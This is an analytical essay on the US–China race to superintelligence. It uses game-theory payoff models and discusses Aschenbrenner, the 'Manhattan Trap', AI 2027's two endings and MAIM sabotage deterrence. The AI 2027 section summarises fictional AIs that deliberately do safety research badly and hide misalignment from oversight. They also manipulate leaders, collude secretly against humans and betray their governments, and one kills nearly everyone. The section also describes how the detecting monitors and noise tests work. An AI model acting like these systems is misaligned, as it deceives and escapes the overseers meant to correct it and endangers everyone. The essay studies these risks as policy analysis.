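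Other proposals concern who should own or control the companies. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman calls for public ownership because he does not trust "oligarchs" with such a weapon. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and require federal approval before companies deploy advanced AI. The bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

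### Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock

In both a prisoner's dilemma and a deadlock, racing is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, so either game would justify a national project. An enforceable treaty would be worth having only in a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner describes a prisoner's dilemma when he objects that "breakout" from a treaty is too easy, since each side would gain by cheating. He also says that even a narrow victory in a close race would probably be "pyrrhic", so he has reason to prefer a reliable halt over such a race.

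But he wants a two-year lead, not a close race, and that lead changes what the United States would accept. The worked model still values mutual restraint at 0.5, places catastrophe as far below losing as losing is below winning, and sets the risk from a single racer at 10%. Suppose a close race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and a long American lead cuts this to 15% because the leader has time for precautions. Suppose the lead also gives the United States a 90% chance of winning if no catastrophe happens.

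| | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either state in a close race | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| United States with a long lead | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.62 | −0.1 | Deadlock |
| China far behind | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.07 | −0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma |

With a long lead, the United States would refuse even a perfectly enforceable halt, because its expected payoff is 0.62 from racing and 0.5 from restraint. China would still welcome a halt. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore starts from a prisoner's dilemma and, if the project succeeds, moves the United States into a deadlock game, in which it prefers racing to a mutual halt.

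The late offer lets China sell its withdrawal, a move the simple game leaves out. This turns the game into a bargain between unequal sides. If China drops out, the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to 10%, and the two states can divide the benefit. Let *b* be China's share of the value of a safe win. China gains by accepting if 0.9*b* − 0.1 is greater than −0.065, which requires a share of more than about 4%. The United States gains if it gives away less than about 21%, so any share in between leaves both better off than racing on.

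In the close race, the same calculation gives a range from 17% to 83%. Waiting thus improves the terms Washington can demand and worsens Beijing's, so Beijing has a reason to stop the American lead from growing, whether by early negotiation, theft or sabotage.

The offer also has to be believable. If superintelligence brings the "complete dominance" that Aschenbrenner predicts, nobody could make the United States keep its promise of noninterference. If China sees only a one-in-five chance that the promise will be kept, a promised share of 20% is worth about 4%, barely enough to accept. Aschenbrenner would make the offer when China knows it is losing, partly to avoid a desperate attack, but he acknowledges in a note that states will then have a strong incentive to disable each other's data centres before the leader gets out of reach.

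### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the race for the sake of argument: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act above all to survive. They then argue that three dangers follow from these premises, and that the winner would have to overcome all three.

One is war. If an American superintelligence would make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China has to treat the project as a threat to its existence. A limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, might seem safer than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this:

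- China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race to win.
- The United States might hide its progress, but a project of this size would show up in its energy use, construction and supply chains.
- China might expect to win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

Better security does not remove the problem. If spies can get in, China keeps pace. If they cannot, it has more reason to attack.

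Another danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman argue that this would be both more likely and more harmful if AGI gave a decisive advantage. Such an advantage requires a sudden leap in power, which would leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control, while competition would push money and people towards making the AI stronger.

The third danger is to American democracy. Whoever controlled the superintelligence would be as dominant at home as abroad, and could stage a coup. A project built quickly and in secret would also escape most public scrutiny. Some advocates want the United States to win because it is a democracy, but the project could end that democracy.

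Aschenbrenner answers that courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American military for centuries, whereas AI companies' special governance arrangements "collapsed the first time they were tested". But the check that officers provide depends on their being human. Aschenbrenner himself warns that robot soldiers and police, programmed to obey, would free a dictator from the risk of a coup or rebellion, and they would remove the same check on the American government. The nuclear chain of command, which he takes as a model, is not reassuring either, because, as Gibbons notes, the president has sole authority to launch.

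Because of these three dangers, Katzke and Futerman see the race as a trust dilemma, or assurance game. They also think a deal is practical. Arms control tends to fail when inspectors cannot tell a weapon from civilian technology, or when the technology is so widespread that inspection exposes other secrets. Both problems apply to ordinary AI. A superintelligence project would stand out because it needs the largest data centres, and no economy depends on superintelligence before it exists. They concede that this could change if developers learned to train across many sites or with far less computing power.

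They would still let the United States seek a general lead in technology. Beall (2025) took a similar position in testimony to a House committee. He promised that America would outcompete China commercially and militarily, but said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and favoured a narrow deal with Beijing if verification proved possible.

### If leaders think the danger is small

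Katzke and Futerman's argument rests partly on the risk of losing control, which a president might think negligible. Suppose, in the worked model, that war, loss of control and dictatorship at home each have a 10% chance of ruining a state that races alone. The state then has a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of avoiding all three and a 27% chance of ruin. That is just above the 25% threshold at which mutual restraint becomes better than racing alone, so the game is an assurance game, as long as a second racer adds little danger. Without the risk of losing control, the chance of ruin falls to 19%, which is below the threshold.

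If leaders put the risk of losing control at 1%, the total risk of ruin falls to 20% and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. It remains a trust dilemma only if they consider ruin much worse. If the gap between losing and ruin is four times the gap between winning and losing, the threshold for a trust dilemma drops to 10%, and the risks of war and dictatorship alone exceed it.

A president who expects to be the one in command, though, may not count dictatorship as a danger. That leaves mainly war, where the argument has a weakness. Katzke and Futerman think China might attack because it could keep the attack limited, but the more limited the attack, the less it would deter the United States from racing. For confident leaders, then, the trust dilemma depends on war being both likely and enormously damaging.

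Aschenbrenner also writes of "extreme safety risks" during an intelligence explosion, but he thinks a long lead would make them manageable, while Katzke and Futerman think that trying to build the lead makes them worse.

### What a winner does next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern grants that the United States could reach AGI a year or two before China, then asks what it would do with that time. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, seek a United Nations ban and bomb Chinese data centres, license its AI to Beijing, or enjoy a year of rapid economic growth while China caught up. Gwern challenges advocates to say which option they would choose and why a future government would carry it out. He does not accept "ask the AGIs" as a plan, because they might recommend one of the same options that leaders are unwilling to take.

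Gwern's precedent is the atomic bomb of 1945. American scientists set out to build it before Hitler could, and kept going after it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project. Their success then gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own.

Aschenbrenner's answer is to trade the lead for a nonproliferation regime. He cites nuclear history as proof that this works, because the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with military power. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 came long after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, and it recognised the Soviet Union and China as nuclear powers. The treaty restrained weaker countries but never disarmed the main rivals, which his plan would need to do. If China refused the offer, Washington would again face Gwern's list.

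A fast enough intelligence explosion would weaken Gwern's objection, because China might never catch up. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* expresses doubt that either country will keep such a large lead for long. Even permanent superiority would protect the United States from a second superintelligence only if a president were willing to use it against a nuclear power.

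### One project or several

Aschenbrenner expected rising costs to leave only two or three leading developers, so the practical choice is between merging a few labs and leaving them separate. If each of three labs has an independent 20% chance of losing its model to spies, the chance that at least one does is 49%. A single merged lab with the same defences has a 20% chance, and the government could probably defend it better. A merged lab would also have one management deciding when to pause. Separate companies can each see the danger and still keep going because they fear that a competitor will, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in their model.

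But one successful theft from a merged project would take everything. Katzke and Futerman add that a single site is easier to destroy in one attack, and that heavy surveillance could put off the best researchers. Having several labs also keeps one group from controlling the only superintelligence, although Aschenbrenner finds this unconvincing, arguing that nobody would restrain the government's nuclear power by giving arsenals to private companies. Thierer objects to the whole idea in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seeing it as a demand for political control that recurs with every major communications technology.

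Whether to race China and whether to merge the labs are separate choices. Anthropic has argued that democracies must stay ahead, but describes the task mainly as not helping China catch up, which does not require a single lab. A government could merge the labs to slow them down, as in Plan B of *AI 2040*, or keep them separate and license what they deploy, as Sanders and Casar propose.

### Takeover, pause and Chinese response

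Government takeover is the hardest step to test before 2028. Aschenbrenner expects officials to act slowly and then suddenly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and a full effort began more than two years later. In the Covid pandemic, Congress took only weeks to approve spending worth more than 10% of national income. The modest measures so far are therefore compatible with his forecast, but so is almost anything else, because the takeover he describes could take forms ranging from contracts to nationalisation.

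Unlike the atomic bomb effort in 1941, a national AGI project would also have to take over technology that companies already sell to the public. Buying shares in AI companies would give the government a claim on their profits, but it would not move their researchers to a secure site or settle who commands the AI. Cappelletti reports that Trump has resisted even calls for more oversight, some of them from the companies' own leaders.

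A six-month pause for safety would cut a 24-month lead over China to 18 months and turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit. The plan relies on the same lead for both safety and bargaining, so each month that the project delays for safety weakens the position from which Washington would make its offer. If China will concede only when it is at least 18 months behind, a 24-month lead allows a delay of at most six months.

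Project leaders would also have to make decisions without knowing how large their lead was. Aschenbrenner imagines them considering a three-month delay because of ambiguous warning signs, just as they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model weights. He admits he isn't confident that a government would handle this well, only that start-ups would handle it worse.

China's response to the announcement depends on the game it thinks it is playing. Aschenbrenner expects Beijing to notice AGI anyway, from soaring company valuations and enormous data centres, and to make an all-out effort. If he is right, announcing a project would do little to intensify that effort. But China may not currently be running the race he describes. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a shortage of resources and the government's priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in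 other ways.

In a trust dilemma, announcing a national AGI project could start the race. With the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's illustration, China holds back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the United States will do the same. An act of Congress funding a programme "dedicated to racing" would push China's estimate of that chance close to zero. Improving security at the labs would send a weaker signal, and Congress could do that without declaring a race.

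## AI 2027 and its race and slowdown endings

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, a Chinese one called DeepCent, and their governments from mid-2025 into the 2030s. The AI Futures Project wrote the story one period at a time and many times scrapped the whole draft and started over. Tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people shaped the result. The writers finished the race ending first, without aiming for any particular outcome. For the slowdown ending, they returned to the branch point and looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control of AI.

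The slowdown ending is therefore a guess at the most likely hopeful outcome, which may still be unlikely. The group thinks slowing down is the better choice at the branch point, but it does not endorse many of the decisions that follow, and it calls the ending's technical assumptions optimistic. The group recommends a deal among all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios reported in July 2026, but neither ending includes such a slowdown.

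### From automated coding to Agent-4

Up to September 2027 the two endings share one plot. These are its main decisions:

| Date | Who chooses | What they know | What they fear | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's executives | Their AI speeds up AI research | American rivals and DeepCent | Put their best AI to work on building better AI |
| Mid-2026 | China's General Secretary | DeepCent is six months behind and short of chips | Losing the race to AGI | Begins to merge China's AI research |
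| February 2027 | China's leaders | Their spies can reach Agent-2 | Better American security | Steal Agent-2's weights |
| August 2027 | The White House | AI now does most AI research, and China is two months behind | A Chinese lead that undermines nuclear deterrence | Concentrates on winning |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's leaders | Agent-4 may be working against them | Handing the lead to China | Keep using Agent-4 |

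OpenBrain's choice sets up a feedback loop. In early 2026 its Agent-1 makes research on algorithms 50% faster. By March 2027 Agent-3 writes code better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Research still moves at only four times its normal pace, because researchers need scarce computing power to test their ideas. By September Agent-4 has raised the pace to about 50 times normal, or a year's progress each week. At that speed a two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary research, which is why the characters treat it as decisive.

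The General Secretary distrusts software companies and would rather invest in manufacturing, but hawks in the Communist Party persuade him that China can no longer ignore the race. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI. Pooling it makes sense against an opponent that has far more chips but divides them among competing companies. DeepCent ends up with about 10% of the world's total, compared with 20% for OpenBrain.

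China's intelligence agencies must decide when to steal a model from OpenBrain. They expect to succeed perhaps only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk being unable to steal it. If Agent-2 is worth twice as much to them, waiting makes sense as long as they have a better than even chance of still getting in. They wait for Agent-2, then copy it in small pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours.

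Before the theft, the President decides against nationalising OpenBrain because advisers from the technology industry warn that doing so would ruin what makes the company valuable. Afterwards, he adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing power to a site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

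By August, American officials are planning for several emergencies. They could seize the data centres of OpenBrain's American competitors and give them to OpenBrain, or bomb China's data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue. Diplomats sketch an arms control treaty, but the administration prefers to widen its lead. In Beijing, doves suggest another theft and hawks want action against Taiwan.

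### The vote on Agent-4

The evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. When researchers add random noise to copies of it, the copies do better on some safety research, as though Agent-4 had been deliberately doing that work badly. Tools that monitor its internal activity suggest it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, but these tools also give false alarms. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the weaker Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement.

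In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The AI Futures Project lists three considerations for the decision-makers: the evidence is "speculative but frightening", China is only a few months behind, and the decision-makers would lose a lot of power by slowing down. Sabotaging DeepCent or negotiating a last-minute treaty could protect the American lead, but both seem extreme. OpenBrain's chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes extra safety training and monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

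The committee's problem fits the worked model, with winning worth 1, losing worth 0 and catastrophe worth −1. Let *q* be the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and would cause a catastrophe. Suppose that OpenBrain otherwise wins if it continues, so continuing is worth 1 − 2*q*. If it slows down, let *w* be the chance that it still wins, this time with a safe AI. If it doesn't, DeepCent wins with an AI that has the same chance *q* of causing a catastrophe. Slowing down is then better when

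*w* > (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*).

If the committee thinks *q* is 10%, it should slow down only if it has at least an 82% chance of winning afterwards. If *q* is 40%, a 43% chance is enough. The committee should also accept worse odds if it considers catastrophe much worse than losing. With *q* at 10%, the required chance falls from 82% to 47% if the gap in value between losing and catastrophe is nine times the gap between winning and losing.

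The committee members' own power affects this calculation. If a member counts the personal loss from slowing down as 0.2, the required chance of winning rises from 43% to 57% when *q* is 40%. A simple game between two states leaves this out because each government is one player with one set of payoffs.

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to continue in one and to slow down in the other, so two members changing sides would reverse the outcome. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, concludes that if AI advances this fast, safety will depend on company insiders because campaigns and legislation will take too long. But in the slowdown ending, the committee decides as it does because of "immense public pressure" and its members' own fear of misalignment. The same outcry precedes the vote to continue, so in the story public pressure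 can matter but may not be enough.

### The race ending

OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to protect Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. The company starts using Agent-5 in November 2027, and Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees only evidence in favour of trusting it.

DeepCent is now three months behind. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and the race continues.

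During 2028 Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while DeepCent's AI does the same in Beijing. Both countries hand over more of their armed forces and factories to AI. The two AIs have different goals, but they secretly agree to support each other against humans.

In 2029 the two governments make a treaty to end the arms race. The AIs propose its central provision, which replaces both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, that is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The deal is a real compromise between the AIs, which would rather not fight each other, but it gives the two governments very little because Consensus-1 inherits its designers' goals. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

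Officials in this ending seem to think they are in a prisoner's dilemma. They race because they believe that pausing alone would hand China the lead. The same belief would lead them to race in an assurance game or deadlock, so their response to China's offer of a mutual pause is better evidence of which game they are in. A government in a prisoner's dilemma prefers a reliable mutual pause to a mutual race and might refuse the offer because it expects cheating, but the President refuses because he expects to win. By November 2027, the American side is acting as if it were in deadlock, as Aschenbrenner's plan calls for once the American lead is long enough. China wants the pause and could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

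The actual payoffs are different again, because both countries' AIs are misaligned and catastrophe is certain if either country races. In the worked model, with both *r* and *p* at 1 and catastrophe at −1, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 to each country and the other three outcomes are worth −1. A country therefore gains nothing by racing, whatever the other does. Stopping alone wouldn't save it either, because the other's AI would still be fatal. Only a pause by both would help, and one was on offer in November 2027.

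The story therefore supports the claim that the characters misjudge their situation. American leaders overestimate the value of winning so much that they turn down the only good outcome, a mistake that "prisoner's dilemma" doesn't quite describe. Fear of Chinese cheating plays a larger part in the slowdown ending.

### The slowdown ending

After voting to slow down, the committee cuts the link that copies of Agent-4 use to share memories. Researchers then isolate older copies and ask each one the same questions about its work. The copies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, is also misaligned, but it reasons in plain English, so it cannot plot unnoticed. It is less useful than Agent-4, speeding up research by a factor of 20 rather than 70.

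In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to merge five trailing American AI companies into OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

By December the slowdown has used up the American lead in AI capability. China fears that America, which has more chips, will soon gain a lead that nobody can close. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if the United States refuses. The governments discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but agree on nothing. Neither wants to be seen to give in, and neither trusts the technology for checking compliance, although their engineers think it would work.

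Switching off the chips would be the easiest arrangement to check, but the AI Futures Project expects each side to assume that the other is still running a few hidden data centres. A country that hid 5% of its computing power could do research at about 5% of its former speed. Even 5% of the pace OpenBrain reached in September 2027 would produce a year's worth of ordinary progress about every 20 weeks. Inspections would therefore have to be more thorough the later a pause began.

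OpenBrain then uses its extra computing power to pull ahead again. In January 2028 it produces Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned. DeepCent suspects its own AI is misaligned but cannot slow down without falling further behind, so the Chinese government settles for a quick fix and hopes it works. By February the American AI speeds up research by a factor of 200 and the Chinese one by a factor of 150, and American cyberattacks are slowing China's progress by 40%.

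The American AI, now called Safer-3, describes three strategies to the President. He can do nothing, race for an overwhelming advantage, or make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and reduces the risk of war. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose". OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April with Safer-4. Some of its safety researchers beg for more time to check it, but the company refuses because DeepCent is so close behind.

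The United States' advantage in chips does explain why it can slow down. The committee calculates that if a slowdown would leave OpenBrain with only an even chance of winning, the company should slow down only if the risk from Agent-4 exceeds one in three. If extra computing power raises that chance to 90%, a risk of just over 5% is enough. China lacks this advantage and keeps racing. Roussel and colleagues called this outcome, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races, "Subversion".

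But the events only partly support this reading. In October the committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its own fears, a month before the merger that secures America's advantage in chips. Officials had drawn up the plan for the merger in August, so they may have been counting on it, but the story does not give this as a reason for the vote. The slowdown is also brief. Within about four months the President is trying to win the race outright, and he turns down a deal with China, as he does in the race ending. In both endings the United States agrees to a treaty only after superintelligence has arrived. They differ in whether it first pauses the race for a few months to make its AI safe.

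The United States' advantage in chips lets it slow down safely, but also gives China a reason to attack before the gap widens. The slowdown ending works out well partly because China considers war but does not start one.

### The treaty of July 2028

At a summit in June, American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2, China's latest AI, is probably misaligned, and they offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. Chinese leaders suspect a trick but agree to run an American-designed test on their own computers, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it may have sabotaged the test, since it effectively runs security at China's data centres, and the talks go no further.

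DeepCent-2 then secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray China. The AIs divide the resources of outer space according to each side's strength, so Safer-4 gets most of them. They also write a decoy treaty for the public, which appears to give both governments nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole arrangement to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy.

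As in the race ending, both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. This is a commitment device, because the more chips a country has replaced, the more it would lose by cheating. A government that broke the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips would have to fight that part of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. The treaty AIs would also look for hidden data centres at home. If the device works, a country does worse by racing alone than by keeping the treaty, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

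The AI Futures Project says this arrangement removes the need for trust between the countries, but it requires each government to trust its own AI. If developers can make a superintelligence follow their instructions, they can also make one enforce a treaty. In both endings, however, at least one of the AIs that design Consensus-1 is misaligned. In the slowdown ending, the treaty of 2028 gives the American government almost as much as outright victory would, while the Chinese government gets about two years of peace. In 2030 the AIs help to overthrow the Chinese government, and a world government under American control follows.

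The treaty's value to everyone else depends on the Oversight Committee, the 10 to 20 executives and officials who control the American AI. They allow a mostly fair election in 2028, and their AI brings prosperity. But the AI Futures Project thinks they could equally well have made their power permanent, and it leaves open whether they give it up. Rodriguez and Cox are more pessimistic and describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

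### Objections to the strategic steps

Some critics find the race ending realistic but think the slowdown ending needs too much luck. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which gives the views of one member of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown contains "wildly optimistic miracles". The AI Futures Project largely concedes this, describing the slowdown ending as its best guess at how people could muddle through with luck, intense alignment work and the right people winning power struggles.

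MIRI also doubts that one American company would be so far ahead, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results. The MIRI author expects rivals to be less than two months behind OpenBrain by early 2027. If so, another American company would take the lead during a pause at OpenBrain before China caught up, and the government would have to merge or restrain all the companies before any of them could safely stop. In the story, the government merges them only after OpenBrain has slowed down. AI Futures Project's 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, considers this possibility, with two competitors only a month behind.

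MIRI's author doubts that Beijing would suddenly "wake up" to AGI in 2026, as it does in the story, because China is often content to follow closely and copy. Chinese spies, in the author's view, would probably keep stealing algorithms instead of risking everything on one model's weights. The author thinks this matters little to the plot, because Washington would react in much the same way if China merely began to nationalise its AI companies. Other readers thought the story underestimated China. MIRI's author, too, thinks China could match or overtake the United States by August 2027 if it pooled its researchers, despite its shortage of chips.

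AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replies that chips decide the race. The group estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, and expected little change by 2027. China has more engineers, but engineers need chips to test their ideas. In the group's model, even a thousandfold increase in the supply of top researchers speeds progress up only 25 times, so having two to four times as many would barely matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander later put the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one and growing.

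If these estimates are right, the asymmetry behind the slowdown ending is real but may not last. The AI Futures Project expected China to make its own advanced chips in large numbers by the early 2030s if export controls stayed weak, or by the late 2030s if the United States enforced them well. It agreed that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came after 2030. A pause that the United States could risk in 2027 might then be too dangerous for it to attempt alone.

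A more basic objection is that winning may be worth less than the scenario assumes. *AI 2027 thoughts*, a sympathetic reader's commentary, notes that more mainstream experts think conquering the world would take a larger lead than the scenario's writers believe. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* doubts that AI will speed up research as much as the story assumes, and that a lead would overturn nuclear deterrence. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discussing the race in general, argues that Chinese developers will probably follow closely, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, unless superintelligence is decisive at once. If these critics are right, T, the payoff from racing alone, is lower than the characters believe, and they have less reason to hurry.

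The reviewer grants that governments might race just because they believed a lead would be decisive, but considers the leaders in the story "extremely unrealistic". The reviewer argues that great powers want stable deterrence, and that nobody in charge of nuclear weapons would be "jubilant", as the Oversight Committee is, at the prospect of a decisive victory over China. In the race ending, the committee's reaction is partly explained by Agent-5, which is manipulating it by that point. But in the slowdown ending, the President chooses to race even though Safer-3, which is on the Americans' side, warns him that racing could lead to nuclear war and offers him a deal.

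Alexander's essay offers a better defence of the logic, though not of the mood. The first state to get superintelligence has a strong incentive to use it before its rival catches up, and a state that expects to come second has a strong incentive to prevent that. He compares this to the period when only the United States had atomic bombs and the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own. The United States did not attack, so the comparison supports the reviewer's case as much as Alexander's.

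Alexander's argument also exposes a weakness in the plot. He thinks a state about to lose might bomb its rival's data centres, or that fear of this might lead to a deal. In the race ending, China is desperate and has its offer refused, but for more than a year it neither attacks nor reaches a deal. It builds up its forces while the American AI grows stronger. If the scenario gave the laggard's incentives as much weight as the leader's, it would probably reach a war or a bargain sooner.

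The reviewer also worries that stories like this one encourage the race they describe, and quotes Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, who said that making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable makes them more likely. Vice President JD Vance has read the scenario, according to Rodriguez and Cox. The AI Futures Project invited people to write alternatives, offered prizes for the best ones, and says it would be happiest if both countries stopped racing. But in *Why America Wins* it also urges readers who care mainly about beating China to support stricter enforcement of chip controls. In the project's scenario, tighter controls and a growing American lead in computing power bring China to the edge of war.

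## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In both endings of *AI 2027*, China falls behind and fears for its survival, yet it never attacks American data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), whose *Superintelligence Strategy* came out a month before the story, expected a state in China's position to sabotage its rival. They argued that fear of sabotage would discourage governments from bidding for dominance at all, and called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar "Threat of Sabotage" regime, and *AI 2040* has a version called mutually assured compute destruction.

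### Why a bid for dominance invites sabotage

A state that builds superintelligence alone and can control it may soon have weapons that no rival can match. If the state can't control it, the AI endangers every country. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals have reason to fear for their survival either way. Better safety work by the leader would do little to reassure them, because it makes loss of control less likely but the leader's dominance more likely.

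The fear of dominance does not depend on any one weapon. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, puts more weight on the leader's ability to invent and build new weapons faster than anyone else. Faster research could, for example, expose submarines, the part of a nuclear arsenal that is hardest to find. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster by 2030. By 2040 that would amount to a century's progress in detecting submarines.

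In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney doubts that promises of peaceful use would remove the fear, for the same reason that Aschenbrenner's offer of noninterference is hard to believe.

An "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement, is the step most likely to provoke sabotage, because it could set off an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja think even the leader's allies would have good reason to worry, since a loss of control would threaten them too.

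They also think sabotage is feasible. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of equipment, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader could remove these weaknesses only by spending time and money that it needs for the race.

Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival's project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this preemption to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that the threat can therefore work even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage.

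Tan's model suggests why deterring a race to AGI might require such a threat. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive retaliation would be, the larger the prize needed to justify a first strike. Suppose that a strike has an even chance of disarming the enemy and brings a loss of 1 either way. If failure brings a further loss of 100, the prize must exceed 102, and if it brings a further loss of 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,002. A race to AGI has no equivalent deterrent, because in Tan's model a state that waits while its rival deploys is just as exposed to catastrophe. The threat of sabotage would add a penalty for racing that a state could avoid by holding back.

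### Measures to prevent a war

MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, as Delaney points out. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. They think states will be tempted by sabotage anyway, and they propose ways to keep it from starting a war.

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly severe responses that both sides understand in advance. A state would begin with spying and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks, and consider physical attacks only as a last resort. Each step would warn the leading state and leave time to negotiate.

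Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building large data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people and the victim would be less likely to mistake it for the start of a wider war. They propose that governments avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that rivals see the fortification as a threat.

Greater openness would help rivals tell a recursion from ordinary uses of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja mention checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres. They expect governments to accept such inspections only with a strong reason, which the threat of sabotage would supply. Over some years, verification could replace much of the initial spying and sabotage.

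These measures require a government to leave its most valuable AI projects open to attack. Delaney's list of measures for supporters of MAIM even includes not seeking the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on and need not resort to missiles. But a project that Chinese spies can enter may also be open to criminals and terrorists, whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep from getting dangerous AI. American security policy may also move towards preventing such attacks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for work on deterring hostile acts against American AI assets, which would include the sabotage MAIM depends on.

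### When the threat works

Sabotage is a response to a rival's move, so this game is sequential, unlike the earlier tables, in which both states chose at once. Mutual restraint is again worth 0.5 (R), racing alone 0.8 (T) and losing to a lone racer −0.1 (S). The leader first decides whether to race. If it races, its rival either accepts defeat or attempts sabotage, which reduces the rival's payoff by *K*, including the risk of retaliation. Sabotage restores parity with probability *s*, giving both states 0.5 before *K* is subtracted. If it fails, the leader still wins.

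The rival gets −0.1 by accepting defeat. Sabotage gives it an average of 0.5*s* − 0.1(1 − *s*) − *K*, which is better when

*s*(R − S) > *K*, or 0.6*s* > *K*.

The leader can work this out too. Suppose sabotage also costs the leader *L*, for ruined equipment or a wider conflict. A leader that expects sabotage gets an average of 0.5*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*) − *L* from racing and 0.5 from restraint. It therefore holds back only when

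*L* > (1 − *s*)(T − R), or *L* > 0.3(1 − *s*).

| Chance that sabotage works | The rival attempts it if *K* is below | The leader holds back if *L* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

Deterrence requires both conditions. If sabotage would harm the rival too much, the leader has no reason to believe the threat. If sabotage would only restore parity, the leader loses nothing by racing, because failure leaves it where restraint would have. If sabotage had an even chance of working and *L* were zero, racing would still be worth 0.65 on average.

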